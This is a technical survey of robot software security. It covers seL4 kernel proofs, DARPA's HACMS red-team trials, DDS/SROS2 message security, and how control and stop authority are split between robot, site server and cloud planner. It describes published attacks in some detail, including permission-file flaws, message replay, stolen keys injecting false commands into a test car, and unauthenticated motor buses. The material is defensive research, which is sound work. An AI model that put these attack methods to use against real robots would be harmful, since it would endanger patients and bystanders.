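The central proof shows that the kernel's C code does exactly what its specification requires. This rules out crashes, overflows and other common faults in the verified code. Further proofs show that, under this specification, a program cannot change or learn data without permission, or deprive another program of its resources. On some types of processor, a separate tool also checks that the compiled program matches the C code, so these guarantees do not depend on the compiler being correct. According to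 Heiser, the first correctness proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of code.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proofs take for granted:

- The hardware works as documented and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 340 lines of low-level Arm code, and the handling of caches, are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right state.
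- Devices with direct memory access are absent or behave properly.
- Secrets do not leak through timing, which the project says the proof does not cover.

Another gap is that, according to seL4's *Verified Configurations*, none of the verified versions takes into account the IOMMU, which a robot would rely on to contain its cameras and graphics processor.

Two proofs completed in 2026 narrowed other gaps. Proofcraft (2026), the company that does much of the proof work, finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors in August. In June it had verified the version of seL4 for real-time systems that mix critical and less critical tasks, which Heiser hadn't expected until 2027. That version can limit a network driver to, for example, 2 microseconds of processor time in every 10, so that the driver can't use up the time the controller needs. But the June proof is for RISC-V processors,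 whereas NVIDIA's robot computers use Arm.

The proofs also cover only one processor core at a time. The seL4 (2026) summit abstracts include a study of the current multi-core version, in which the lock that stops cores from interfering with one another can add around 50% overhead to critical operations. The study proposes running a separate kernel on each core instead, a design that is still being verified. A humanoid's main computer may need many Arm cores, real-time scheduling and an IOMMU together, and as of September 2026 the proofs did not cover that combination.

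### The HACMS trials

In the 2010s, DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested seL4 against skilled attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) describes the programme's two aircraft: a modified hobby quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. Each had a flight computer that kept it in the air and a mission computer that handled the camera and communication with the ground.

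The attackers, a "red team" of professional testers, had the design documents, the source code and the finished programs. They easily broke into the original quadcopter. They broke into the original helicopter in less than an hour by exploiting configuration and memory faults in other companies' components.

The engineers then rebuilt the software in stages. On the helicopter, they first ran the existing Linux system in a virtual machine on seL4. Later they rewrote critical parts in a language that rules out common memory errors, and generated the connections between components from a checked model of the whole system. According to Fisher, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, the mission computer ended up with two partitions, one for the security-critical code, including the link to the flight computer, and one for the camera software running on Linux.

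DARPA's *HACMS* reports that the red team had six weeks to break into the rebuilt helicopter and failed. DARPA then let it start inside the camera partition. The team could not get out of the partition or disrupt anything else, even when it tried again with the helicopter in flight and two test pilots on board. Cofer and colleagues describe two of the in-flight attacks, one from an infected USB device and the other from camera software that tried to change the helicopter's route.

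DARPA writes that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to remain in their partition, but this is too strong because the guarantee depends on the assumptions above. The red team found no break in isolation in the verified components, and its final report described the vehicles more cautiously as resilient against "most forms of attack".

The helicopter's flight computer still ran VxWorks, a commercial real-time system without a proof like seL4's. The engineers accepted this because only the mission computer connected it to the outside world. A robot maker could likewise keep an unverified motor controller behind a verified barrier. The helicopter's engineers also assumed that every command from an authorized user was legitimate, even one that would crash the aircraft. Designers of a hospital robot can't make that assumption, because the robot's AI model is an authorized sender and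 may be wrong or hijacked.

### Deployments and tests in 2025 and 2026

seL4 is now in mass-produced machines, though not yet in humanoids. The Chinese carmaker NIO introduced it in the ONVO L60 electric car in 2024 and has since extended it to updated versions of other models, Heiser reports. Collins Aerospace (2025) ran its software for missions with several drones, without modification, in a virtual machine on seL4. The test used real hardware connected to a simulated flight.

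DARPA is also trying to apply these methods to existing military equipment. As one demonstration, the US Air Force is refitting the MQ-9 Reaper drone, according to CSIAC's *DARPA Calls on Industry to Assist With Improving, Strengthening DoD Cybersecurity*. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes projects of about 24 months that will record the cost, time and expertise needed. In a set of smaller projects, red teams will attack each system before and after the changes. Those comparisons could be more informative than the HACMS result because they will come from several systems and include the effort involved.

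The seL4 Summit (2026) included the work closest to ground robots. DornerWorks, an American engineering company, put seL4 on the Throwbot 3, a small reconnaissance robot that soldiers and police throw into buildings. Another company, Trusted Science and Technology, is moving ROS 2 onto seL4 for the US Army's unmanned ground vehicles. One of its prototypes keeps a reduced Linux underneath ROS 2, and another runs ROS 2 directly on seL4. The summit abstracts report no attack trials on either company's system.

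### Comparing the designs

Most robot developers start with Linux and ROS 2, where programs run as separate processes on one large kernel. ROS 2 can add permissions for messages, but these don't help once an attacker controls the kernel.

A certified real-time system such as QNX has a much smaller kernel and runs its drivers outside it. Certification involves evidence about how engineers developed and tested the software, which is valuable but weaker than a proof. Heiser points out that researchers have found critical vulnerabilities in QNX and in two similar commercial systems, INTEGRITY and Lynx.

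Halos Core, NVIDIA's safety operating system for its IGX Thor robot computer, combines Linux and QNX. A hypervisor runs the AI and other applications in a Linux virtual machine and the safety-critical functions in a QNX one. The chip also has a "safety island", a small processor with its own power, clocks and connections, which can send a stop signal if the main processor fails. Firewalls inside the chip and memory maps for its devices restrict what each part can access.

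NVIDIA also sells a Linux-only version of Halos Core without the hypervisor or the QNX machine, so a buyer cannot tell from the product's name how strong the separation is. Both versions are in early access. Outside assessors have examined parts of the system, but NVIDIA says its robotics middleware is not yet available for safety applications.

*AEROS* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), another research design, works at a higher level. It treats a robot's skills as installable packages. Before a skill runs, a separate layer checks whether the package may use the requested actuator and whether the action is too risky. In simulation, this layer blocked every forbidden request in 1,800 checks, but these were 18 types of request repeated 100 times, and fixed rules give the same answer each time. AEROS runs on top of ROS 2 and checks only requests that pass through it, so it needs a lower-level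 barrier to stop a hijacked program from bypassing it. If its single planning agent crashes, the whole system halts, which might make a walking robot fall.

*Building Secure Embodied Agents for Personalized Environments* (Patwardhan, 2025) applies capabilities to code that an AI model writes at run time. The code runs in WebAssembly, a format that originated in web browsers, and can call only the functions it has been given. This cut privileged operations by 95%. The test machine was a "smart couch" that monitors health and adjusts for comfort, so the test did not involve balance control.

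| Design | What it separates | Reported speed | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux with ROS 2 | Processes on one shared kernel | Cycle length off by up to 321.5 microseconds in Yen and colleagues' test | The kernel and the drivers inside it |
| QNX | Drivers and applications, outside a small kernel | Depends on the hardware | That the kernel has no faults |
| Halos Core with QNX | AI from safety functions, with a separate safety processor | NVIDIA gives no figure for the cost of isolation | The hypervisor; NVIDIA cites certification, not a proof like seL4's |
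| Jiao | Linux from motor control, and both from the brakes | Cycle length off by up to 32.8 microseconds | The hypervisor, and fault detection, which the team has yet to test with deliberate faults |
| AEROS | Permissions of skill packages, with no barrier in the kernel | Under 0.01 milliseconds per check | Everything beneath it, and its behaviour on a real robot |
| Patwardhan's agent | AI-written code from the rest of the system | AI model answers in under 200 milliseconds | The software that runs WebAssembly, and the operating system below |

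The speed figures measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the designs. None covers the full overhead of isolation, which would include the processor cores and memory that a partition reserves but does not use.

### Drivers, models and settings

The main objection to verified kernels is that robots seldom fail because of the kernel. Drivers are the most error-prone part of an operating system, nobody can prove that an AI model will choose the right movement, and a correct kernel will still enforce a bad configuration. For example, if an engineer mistakenly gives the AI program access to the motor bus, seL4 will enforce that permission like any other.

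Supporters reply that isolation limits what a failure can reach. The best evidence is the HACMS camera partition, where the attackers controlled everything inside and still couldn't affect the flight. With the same arrangement on a robot, only the kernel, the bus driver, the controller, the command gate and the configuration would have to be correct. The argument is convincing for cameras, speech and Wi-Fi setup, but not for the bus driver. The driver needs access to the motors to do its job, so a fault in it can move the robot however good the kernel is.

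The remaining software may be small enough to verify separately. LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, has an Ethernet driver of 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver for the same hardware. The American company Galois has verified an existing Ethernet driver written in C, although it used simplified stand-ins for the calls to seL4. LionsOS can also run an unmodified Linux driver in its own virtual machine, but Heiser advises against this for safety-critical devices. seL4 has a tool that provably configures the system to match a written description of access rights, but engineers still have to get that description right.

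Safety-critical settings also have to stay correct after delivery. According to Yen and colleagues, force limits and the settings that determine how strongly a motor corrects its position are both critical to safety and frequently adjusted, often by people who don't know how the underlying system works. Their design checks each new value against declared bounds and keeps the last good settings if the check fails.

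The need for expertise has been another obstacle. Heiser writes that most of the successful seL4 products so far involved either seL4's creators or several graduates of their university. LionsOS and a commercial system called Kry10 are meant to make seL4 easier to use, and AI may help too. At the September summit, John Hatcliff of Kansas State University described AI agents that write seL4 components along with their specifications, tests and proofs, while people review the work at set points.

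Even with perfect isolation, the robot loses the function of any part that fails. A crash in the hospital robot's camera partition can't move the legs, but the robot may be halfway down a corridor with a box in its hands and no view of the patient in front of it. The controller needs a safe response to missing data, and an engineer has to design and test that response for each robot.

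## Messages between a robot's programs and motors

Once the operating system has separated a robot's programs, they need a controlled way to exchange data. Many robots use ROS 2, in which each working part of a program is a *node*. A node publishes messages on a *topic*, a named channel such as "velocity commands", and every node subscribed to that topic receives them. Because nodes don't address messages to particular recipients, engineers can replace the planner without rewriting the controller.

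Topics suit data that flows continuously. ROS 2 has *services* for a single request and reply, such as asking for the current map. A node's settings, such as a maximum speed, are called *parameters*, and other nodes can change them. An intruder who can't send velocity commands might still raise the speed limit, so parameters need protection too.

ROS 2 normally delivers messages through the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a messaging standard from the Object Management Group (OMG), an industry body. Each program announces itself and its topics on the network, a step known as *discovery*, and programs with matching topics then exchange data directly, without a central server. A subscriber can also set a deadline for the next message, so a controller can quickly detect that the camera images have stopped.

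*SROS2* (Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues, 2022) reports that DDS by default lets any program join without proving its identity and sends messages unencrypted. Anyone who gets onto the internal network of a robot with these defaults can read its camera images and publish velocity commands.

### One velocity command through DDS Security

The hospital robot's planner might publish the command "forward at 0.5 metres per second" to a topic that its controller subscribes to. DDS Security is an optional extension that adds authentication, access control and encryption to such exchanges.

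Before delivery, the German integrator creates a *certificate authority*, a key pair whose private half signs the robot's security files. Each program receives its own key pair and a *certificate*, a signed file that ties the program's name to its public key. It also receives a signed *permissions file*, which lists the topics it may publish and read. A signed *governance file* sets rules for the whole network, such as which messages to encrypt. Lauser, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Data Distribution and Redistribution*, describe what happens when the robot starts:

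1. The planner and the controller discover each other. The planner sends its certificate, its permissions file, a random number and a temporary public key.
2. The controller checks the certificate and replies with the same items of its own, plus a signature over both random numbers and both temporary keys. The planner checks this and returns its own signature. An impostor with a copied certificate fails here for lack of the private key, and a recording of an earlier exchange fails because the random numbers are new.
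3. Both sides compute a shared secret. In the simplest version of the method, the planner picks a secret number *a* and sends *g*<sup>*a*</sup>, the controller picks *b* and sends *g*<sup>*b*</sup>, and both can work out *g*<sup>*ab*</sup>. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a huge prime, so an eavesdropper who saw both messages has no practical way to do the same.
4. Each side checks that the authority signed the other's permissions file and that the file names the same program as the certificate. The controller accepts velocity commands from the planner only if the planner's file allows them.
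5. The planner uses the shared secret to send the controller a key for this topic. Every authorized subscriber gets the same key.
6. The planner encrypts the command with this key and adds a *tag*, a 16-byte check value that nobody can feasibly compute without the key. The controller checks the tag, decrypts the message and reads "0.5".

Only the last step repeats for each command. Because the topic key is shared, a logging program that is only allowed to read velocity commands also holds the key used to produce valid tags, so an attacker who hijacks it could pose as the planner. DDS Security has a stricter setting that adds a separate tag for each receiver, but OpenDDS, the free implementation that Lauser and colleagues tested, did not support it.

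### What the SROS2 tools generate

Writing these files by hand is error-prone, so ROS 2 comes with SROS2, a set of tools that generates them. Programs that share one identity and one set of permissions form an *enclave*. ROS 2's *Understanding the security keystore* lists six files for each enclave: its private key, its certificate, its permissions file, the governance file and two certificates from the authority. Whoever holds the authority's private key can admit new programs and change permissions. The robot doesn't need that key to run, so the integrator can keep it offline, where an intruder on the robot cannot find it.

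The governance file that SROS2 writes blocks unauthenticated programs, encrypts the data and signs each message as a whole. The permissions are harder to get right. SROS2 can generate a policy from the topics in use on a running robot, but this snapshot can miss brief events such as service requests. Engineers then turn on access control, check what it blocks, add permissions and try again. A wildcard, which allows every topic whose name fits a pattern, saves much of this work. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues consider wildcards a usable compromise where names change during operation, as in a fleet that robots join and leave.

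Suppose a wildcard in the permissions file lets the hospital robot's camera program publish on any topic. An attacker who hijacks the program can send velocity commands, and even if messages are encrypted, the controller will accept them because the certificate is genuine, the file allows the topic and the tag is correct. The same can happen if developers run the camera and planner nodes in one process, because the nodes then share an enclave.

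### Flaws in secure ROS 2 since 2022

In *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, Deng, Xu and colleagues (2022) examined SROS2 with a model checker, a program that searches a system's possible states for violations of its rules. They found four flaws. After an owner withdrew a robot's permissions, the robot could keep them by presenting an old permissions file whose signature was still valid. It could also keep them by leaving its nodes running, because DDS read the permissions only at start-up. A default setting revealed which nodes were communicating, and permissions files in official example projects gave each robot more information about the others than it needed.

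The attacks required control of one robot in a fleet. In a simulation, that robot reported a false position for another robot, and the central planner steered the targeted robot into obstacles. In tests with real TurtleBot 3 robots, the targeted robot hit walls and other robots when its own obstacle avoidance was off, but stopped when it was on.

These findings are now partly out of date. According to the researchers' website, *secure sros2*, the ROS 2 developers added certificate revocation to their development version in July 2022, initially as a manual procedure. OMG says that version 1.2 of DDS Security, released in 2024, can change keys to support revocation, expiry and new access rights in long-running systems. RTI, which sells DDS software, lists certificate revocation among its product's features. However, according to an entry in the issue list for OMG's *DDS Security*, still open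 in December 2025, existing governance files fail the validity check for version 1.2's new format.

Some DDS products checked the signature on permissions files incorrectly, so an attacker with a valid certificate could take full control of the network, according to OSV's *CVE-2023-24010* (2025). *Supply Chain Exploitation of Secure ROS 2 Systems* (Sakib, Martinez and colleagues, 2025) describes what appears to be the same problem, in which a node signs its own permissions, and links it to SROS2's default of using a single authority for both identities and permissions. DDS allows a separate authority for each, which looks like an easy precaution.

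Lauser and colleagues used a prover, software that checks mathematical proofs about a protocol, to confirm that the authentication steps are sound if the underlying cryptography is. They also proved that an outsider can't read or forge the encrypted messages. But an outsider may be able to record a message and send it again, because the receiver doesn't check whether a message's encryption counter has been used before. *Robot Operating System 2* (2022), the ROS 2 developers' design paper, had said that encryption prevents such replays. A replay could repeat an old "forward" command after someone has stepped in front of the robot.

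The researchers demonstrated the replay on messages with encrypted data but unprotected sequence numbers, which give the order of messages. Signing the whole message, which SROS2 does by default, blocks the replay. An engineer who turns signing off to save time would make the replay possible again.

Sakib and colleagues attacked the SROS2 tools instead of the protocol. They made an altered copy that secretly passed on the keys it generated, and installed it on a system that controlled a small self-driving car, the Quanser QCar2. The attacking computer couldn't see any of the car's protected topics until it had the keys. It then joined as a legitimate participant and sent false messages 60 times a second, which overrode the real ones. The car braked on a clear path, accelerated into a crash and turned off its route. False camera results made it stop too early or miss a stop sign.

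The cryptography worked as designed throughout, but nothing checked the origin of the security tools. The attack required a computer on the car's private network. The results table describes one trial for each type of false message, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how reliably it works. Keys can also leak from the robot itself. DiLuoffo, Michalson and Sunar (2019), in *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy*, exploited DDS Security's assumption that the underlying operating system is secure.

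### What encryption costs

Sakib and colleagues cite research in which developers often switched DDS Security off because it slowed their robots. Early measurements gave them some reason to, since SROS2 almost doubled the delay in some wired tests in *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2* (2018). In a later test, reported in *Comparison of Middlewares in Edge-to-Edge and Edge-to-Cloud Communication for Distributed ROS2 Systems* (2023), security raised the average delay by about 7%, from 72.11 to 77.35 milliseconds, and processor use was 0.06% with or without it.

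Gambo, Islam and colleagues (2026) report the newest figures in *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication*, from tests on desktop computers rather than robots. Over Wi-Fi, the average delay ranged from 1.9 milliseconds for 32-byte messages to 3.5 for 8,192-byte messages without security, and from 2.1 to 4.0 with it. The longest delays, which matter most for a deadline, stayed about the same. Over a cable, security slowed small messages noticeably because encryption adds a fixed overhead to each one. Packing several messages together spreads that overhead, but a velocity command would then have to wait for the others.

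The delivery setting made a bigger difference than encryption did. More than 70% of messages sent over Wi-Fi failed to arrive in "best effort" mode, which doesn't resend lost messages, but all arrived in "reliable" mode.

How much the delay added by security matters depends on how often the robot sends commands. At 20 velocity commands a second, commands are 50 milliseconds apart, so an extra fraction of a millisecond hardly matters. Control topics on four-legged robots run at 100 to 1,000 messages a second, according to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026). At 1,000 messages a second, the interval is one millisecond, and the Wi-Fi link in Gambo and colleagues' test would be too slow even without encryption. Fast control loops therefore belong on the robot's own wiring, and engineers need to measure the delay that security adds there, on the actual computer and under full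 load.

### The last stretch to the motor

DDS Security protects the command only until it reaches the controller. The controller calculates what each joint should do, and a driver sends the result over the motor bus, which often uses CAN or EtherCAT.

CAN, which comes from the car industry, connects all devices to the same pair of wires. Each message has a number that identifies its content, such as "target torque, left knee", but nothing that proves who sent it, and any device can use any number. In EtherCAT, the controller sends a message that passes through the drives one after another, and each drive reads its own command and inserts its measurements. This is faster, but the basic protocol has no authentication either. Safety versions of both add checksums, counters and time limits, which catch lost and damaged messages but not deliberate forgeries.

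An attacker may not need to touch the wires. In the Hypershell exoskeleton that Mayoral-Vilches and his team examined, the main board that accepted Bluetooth commands from anyone in range also controls the two motor units over CAN.

Adding authentication to classic CAN is difficult because a message holds at most 8 bytes of data, half the size of a DDS tag. One scheme for cars shortens the tag to 3 bytes and adds a 1-byte counter against replays, which leaves only 4 bytes for the command. A random guess at the tag succeeds about once in 17 million tries. Time is also limited, since a full message takes just over a tenth of a millisecond at classic CAN's top speed of 1 million bits a second, and one bus can carry at most nine in each one-millisecond control cycle. Messages in a newer version, CAN FD, hold up to 64 bytes. The drives must also check the tags, so the hospital robot's German integrator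 would need the Chinese motor maker to change its firmware.

### Protecting the bus

Besides authenticating each message, the integrator can put a gateway in front of the bus or keep the bus physically separate from other networks. The gateway is the only component connected to the bus, and it passes on only permitted commands. This fits Surve and colleagues' recommendation that every interface in a humanoid should restrict who may communicate and what they may send, enforce safe bounds, and keep a record.

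| Option | What it blocks | What can still get through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated bus messages | False commands from a device that someone has attached to the wires | Commands from a hijacked controller, which holds the key | New drive firmware, a key for each drive and space in every message |
| Guarded gateway | Commands from unauthorized programs and values outside fixed limits | Commands from a device attached between the gateway and the motors | Another component that has to meet every deadline |
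| Physical separation | Intruders on any network without a path to the bus | Tampering by someone who opens the casing, or by malicious drive firmware | Extra wiring or computers, and harder remote maintenance |

For the hospital robot, a gateway combined with separation looks like the best first step. The attacks on robots already on sale came mostly through Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and cloud services, and the gateway works with the existing drives. Authenticated bus messages become more useful if strangers can reach the wiring or if staff regularly swap parts such as hands.

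Even with all three, the motors can receive a dangerous command. Authentication establishes who sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way. If the vision-language-action model wrongly estimates the distance to a patient, its program will still correctly sign and encrypt the resulting command. Two authentic commands can also be dangerous together. ROS 2 lets several nodes publish on the same topic, so the planner may command the robot to pass a bed on the left while a remote operator steers it to the right, and a controller that follows each in turn could drive the robot into the bed. The command gate therefore has to check the movement itself, regardless of who or what sent the command.

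## Dividing control between robot, site and cloud

A motor drive, the robot's main computer, a server in the building and a distant data centre can each run some of the programs that produce and check movements. Where a program can run depends largely on how much delay its task tolerates. A computer can calculate a movement without having the authority to carry it out.

### Five control loops

A control loop measures something, calculates a correction, applies it and repeats. A humanoid robot has several, most of which set targets for a faster loop.

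1. Motor current. The drive measures the current in the motor and adjusts the voltage, typically 10,000 times a second or more. This loop runs on a chip in the drive, since the motor bus is too slow for it.
2. Balance. In Figure's Helix 02 this loop runs 1,000 times a second, on the robot.
3. Movement policy. The vision-language-action model chooses the next movements, 200 times a second in Helix 02. Many other models return a *chunk* of 10 to 50 future actions per call, so they can run less often, on the robot or on a server nearby. Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories*, give the example of π0, a widely used model that a robot calls about twice a second.
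4. Task planning. The planner in Figure's *Helix*, the 2025 predecessor of Helix 02, ran 7 to 9 times a second on the robot. Planning can also tolerate a trip to the cloud, because a step such as "walk to the shelf" lasts several seconds.
5. Fleet learning. Engineers collect data from many robots and train better models in a data centre. Ando, in *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, allows seconds to days for work at this level.

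A controller can be trained in one place and run in another. Figure trained the Helix 02 balance controller on more than 1,000 hours of human movement, in over 200,000 parallel simulated environments, but the finished network is small enough to run on the robot.

### Why balance stays on the robot

A standing humanoid behaves roughly like an inverted pendulum, a weight on top of a stick that pivots at the ground. The further it leans, the harder gravity pulls it over. For small angles, the lean θ follows θ″ = (*g*/*h*)θ, where *g* is gravitational acceleration and *h* is the height of the centre of mass. A growing lean therefore increases by a factor of *e*<sup>λ*t*</sup> in time *t*, where the growth rate λ is √(*g*/*h*).

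With the robot's centre of mass 0.9 metres up, λ, the exponential growth rate of an uncorrected lean, is about 3.3 per second. A one-degree lean grows to about 1.9 degrees in 200 milliseconds and 27 degrees in one second, by which time the robot is falling.

The model puts all the mass at one point on a rigid leg. A real robot's mass is spread out, so it topples a little more slowly, and it can push with its ankles, swing its arms or take a step. How fast the lean grows also depends on the starting motion. If the robot leans but is momentarily still, the lean grows by a factor of only 1.2 in 200 milliseconds and about 14 in a second.

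The growth rate alone doesn't rule out balancing from the cloud. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026) calculated in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* that a nearby data centre could return π0's output over a wired connection in 23 milliseconds. The lean would grow by only 8% in that time. With a distant data centre and a 4G connection, the output would take 273 milliseconds, and the lean would more than double. But a balance controller has to work even with the worst delay, and a wireless link that usually responds in 20 milliseconds can drop out for a second. The pendulum model also leaves out the landing of a foot, which changes the forces on the robot within milliseconds.

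### Three arrangements

Balance control stays on the robot, but designers have three main options for where to run the slower control loops. They can run everything on board, as the original Helix did. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* is a movement model for robots that have to work without a network. Another option is a site server, which runs movement models for many robots and sends chunks of actions back over Wi-Fi.

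The third arrangement is cloud planning with local control. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a planner that developers reach through a streaming connection and that calls movement models and navigation programs as tools. This division works because an instruction in words contains very little data. Splitting a single model between a server and the robot is much less attractive. Jiang and colleagues calculated that if π0's vision and language part ran on a server and its action part on the robot, the intermediate data alone would take 44 milliseconds to arrive over Wi-Fi 7 and 258 milliseconds over 5G, so in most cases running the whole model on the robot would be faster.

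*PhyAI* (2026) divides the total delay into sensing, transfer, queueing, inference (running the model) and actuation. A server's more powerful GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models) shortens inference, but using a server adds network transfer and queueing. The table combines calculations by Jiang and colleagues with measurements from three teams, including Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (*Offload or Overload*, 2026) and Xu, Tan and colleagues (*VLA-HWBench*, 2026). Orin and Thor are NVIDIA computers for robots, A100 and B100 are its data-centre GPUs, and π0.5 is the successor to π0.

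| Model and hardware | Delay per call | Source |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 on Jetson AGX Orin | 440 ms | Measured, Pohland and colleagues |
| π0.5 on Jetson Thor | 144 ms | Measured, Pohland and colleagues |
| π0.5 on Jetson Thor, before and after optimization | 318 ms, then 44 ms | Measured, Xu and colleagues |
| π0 on Jetson Thor, limited to 70 watts | 156 ms | Measured, Adamopoulos and colleagues |
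| π0 on Jetson Thor | 53 ms | Calculated, Jiang and colleagues |
| π0.5 on A100, without the network | 60 ms | Measured, Pohland and colleagues |
| π0 on B100, over Wi-Fi 7 | 8 ms | Calculated, Jiang and colleagues |

The calculated figures assume nearly ideal software, which explains part of the gap between 53 and 156 milliseconds on the same chip. Xu and colleagues made π0.5 about seven times faster by compiling it, replacing the program that runs it and storing its parameters in 4 bits each. A robot that seems to need a server may therefore only need better software. But the fastest 4-bit software existed for just two of the 18 models they tested, and the changes affected the robot's behaviour. Compiling the model could even flip a gripper command, so engineers need to repeat their safety tests after making such changes.

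Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads from memory, often limits a robot's computer. One of the tested models, VLA-0, writes its actions as text, 208 pieces per call, and the chip has to read nearly all of the model's 3.75 billion parameters again for each piece. At two bytes per parameter, that is 7.5 gigabytes. Thor reads 273 gigabytes a second, so each piece takes about 27 milliseconds and a call should take about 5.7 seconds. Xu and colleagues measured 6.3 seconds. GR00T N1.7, which is only slightly smaller but refines a whole chunk of actions in a few steps, was 53 times faster. Cameras use the same memory, and Grover, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* that this competition causes sudden delays, as does a chip slowing itself down when it gets hot.

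### What delay does to a task

Pohland and colleagues had two small robot arms pass a roll of tape between them and put it in a box. With π0.5 running on the A100 or Thor, the arms succeeded in 80% of 20 attempts. With Orin they succeeded in 30%, because they ran out of actions before the next chunk arrived and moved jerkily. In a separate test on a desktop server, extra network delay averaging 10 milliseconds each way reduced success from 80% to 70%. If the team again made 20 attempts, that is a difference of two successes and could be chance, but the drop on Orin is too large to dismiss as chance.

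A long chunk of actions keeps the robot moving while a slow model computes the next chunk, but it makes the robot slower to react. At 20 actions a second, 50 actions last 2.5 seconds, and a robot that finishes them all before looking again could miss a person stepping in front of it. Pausing for each new chunk also slows the robot's work. *vla.cpp* (2026) reports a test in which an industrial arm carried out 25 actions and then paused for the next chunk. The round trip took between 0.1 and 3.7 seconds, depending on the software and hardware that ran the model, and the arm's average rate fell from 17.7 to 5.0 actions a second as the round trip lengthened.

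### Energy, memory and shared servers

According to measurements by Pohland and colleagues, a robot that has to map its surroundings, plan, navigate and handle objects needs about 50 gigabytes of memory for its models and operating system, but the Orin they used has 32 gigabytes. They estimated that Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with one arm, would run several hours longer on a charge if a server did the computing and a 6-watt Raspberry Pi replaced the robot's onboard GPU.

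In *xORICF*, Meseguer Valenzuela and Bartolín Arnau moved a person detector and a small language model from a mobile robot's Jetson Orin NX to a nearby server. The median load on the robot's processor fell from 95% to 16%. They calculated a 65.8% energy saving using a formula that assumes 5 watts when idle and 25 at full load. However, the robots tested in *Intra-DP* (2025) drew 95% of their active power even when idle, so moving the computation may save little energy unless the designer also removes the GPU. Without a GPU, the robot may have no way to run a movement model when the connection fails.

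Sharing a server can be much cheaper than equipping every robot. Adamopoulos and colleagues' system served an average of 20 robots from one RTX 6000 Pro GPU, and up to 64 from a server with four. The single GPU costs about $16,000, against $5,500 for each Thor. At least 98% of answers arrived within the time a Thor would have taken. At two calls a second, a 2% failure rate still means a late answer for each robot about every 25 seconds. The team simulated the robots' requests and modelled the Wi-Fi delay, so performance in a real building could be worse.

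When Pohland and colleagues tested a real Wi-Fi network, the average round-trip time for an otherwise idle device rose to almost 25 milliseconds as more robots sent data. Lossless video from three cameras used about 100 megabits a second, and stronger compression, which discards some detail, made the robot arms less successful. Sending images only when they are needed as input to the model, about twice a second for π0, would reduce the traffic considerably.

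### Who may propose, approve, override and stop

The most capable model in the system doesn't have to be the one in charge. Ando proposes that the cloud may only suggest plans, that the site level approves, changes or rejects them, and that the robot keeps the final say over movement and stopping. This is a design proposal without test results. Applied to the hospital robot, with people added, the rules could look like this:

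| Party | Propose | Approve | Override | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse beside the robot | Tasks | Steps that need a person's consent | Can cancel a task | Yes, without a login |
| Cloud planner | Steps of a task | No | No | Can request a controlled stop |
| Movement model | Movements | No | No | Can request a controlled stop |
| Site server | No | Steps, under the hospital's rules | Can change or reject a step | Can request a controlled stop |
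| Remote operator | Movements, after taking control | No | The planner and movement model | Can request a controlled stop |
| Command gate on the robot | No | Every movement | Can change or block any movement | Yes |
| Emergency stop circuit | No | No | Everything above | Yes |

If the site server also runs the movement model, the same machine proposes movements and approves the steps that lead to them. An intruder on that server would control both functions, which is a strong reason to keep the final check on the robot.

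Ando would give the cloud no direct power to stop a robot. By contrast, Parada (2026) says in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that Google DeepMind's planner can bring the robot to a safe stop when someone comes too close. The two approaches are compatible if the robot accepts a stop request from any authenticated party, carries out the stop itself and never depends on such a request for a safety function. But anyone who stole the cloud's credentials could then halt a whole fleet. A hospital might accept that risk for robots that fetch boxes, but not for one that is holding up a patient.

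### Lost connections and stale commands

If the hospital robot loses contact with its planner, it can finish the current step and wait. If it loses a site server that runs its movement model, it can only finish the current chunk, which in the *vla.cpp* test would be at most 1.25 seconds of movement. It then has to hold still while the balance loop keeps running. The server can send a regular signal so that the robot detects a loss quickly and starts its fallback when several signals in a row are missing.

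Ando lists four possible fallbacks: stop, retreat, ask for clarification, or hand over to a remote operator. A remote operator needs a connection, so this option doesn't work when the network has failed. A robot that stops where it is may block a corridor, so the integrator needs to choose safe waiting places in advance. An attacker can cut the connection by jamming the Wi-Fi, so the fallback must not relax any checks, for example by opening an unprotected Bluetooth channel. When the connection returns, the robot should discard the old plan, report its position and wait for a new one.

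A slow answer from the cloud can be more dangerous than no answer. The answer describes the scene when the camera took the picture, and the scene may have changed since, as *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) points out. Ando would give every proposal an expiry time, for example 500 milliseconds. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 70 centimetres in that time, so movements near people need a shorter limit, while an instruction such as "go to the storeroom" could stay valid for minutes.

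The age of a movement command should be measured from when the robot took the picture the command is based on, not from when the server replied. The robot can number each picture, require the command to carry the same number, and measure the elapsed time on its own clock, so it doesn't have to trust the server's clock. If the robot also accepts each number only once, and the command's signature covers the number, an attacker cannot reuse an old command.

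### Conflicting controllers and remote operators

If the planner and a remote operator steer the hospital robot in opposite directions, a *lease* can determine which one it follows. The robot grants control of its movements to one party at a time, for a few seconds, and gives each grant a higher number than the last. The holder attaches this number to every command and must keep renewing the lease to stay in control. If the operator takes over while the planner holds lease 41, the robot issues lease 42 to the operator and ignores any command marked 41, including those still on their way.

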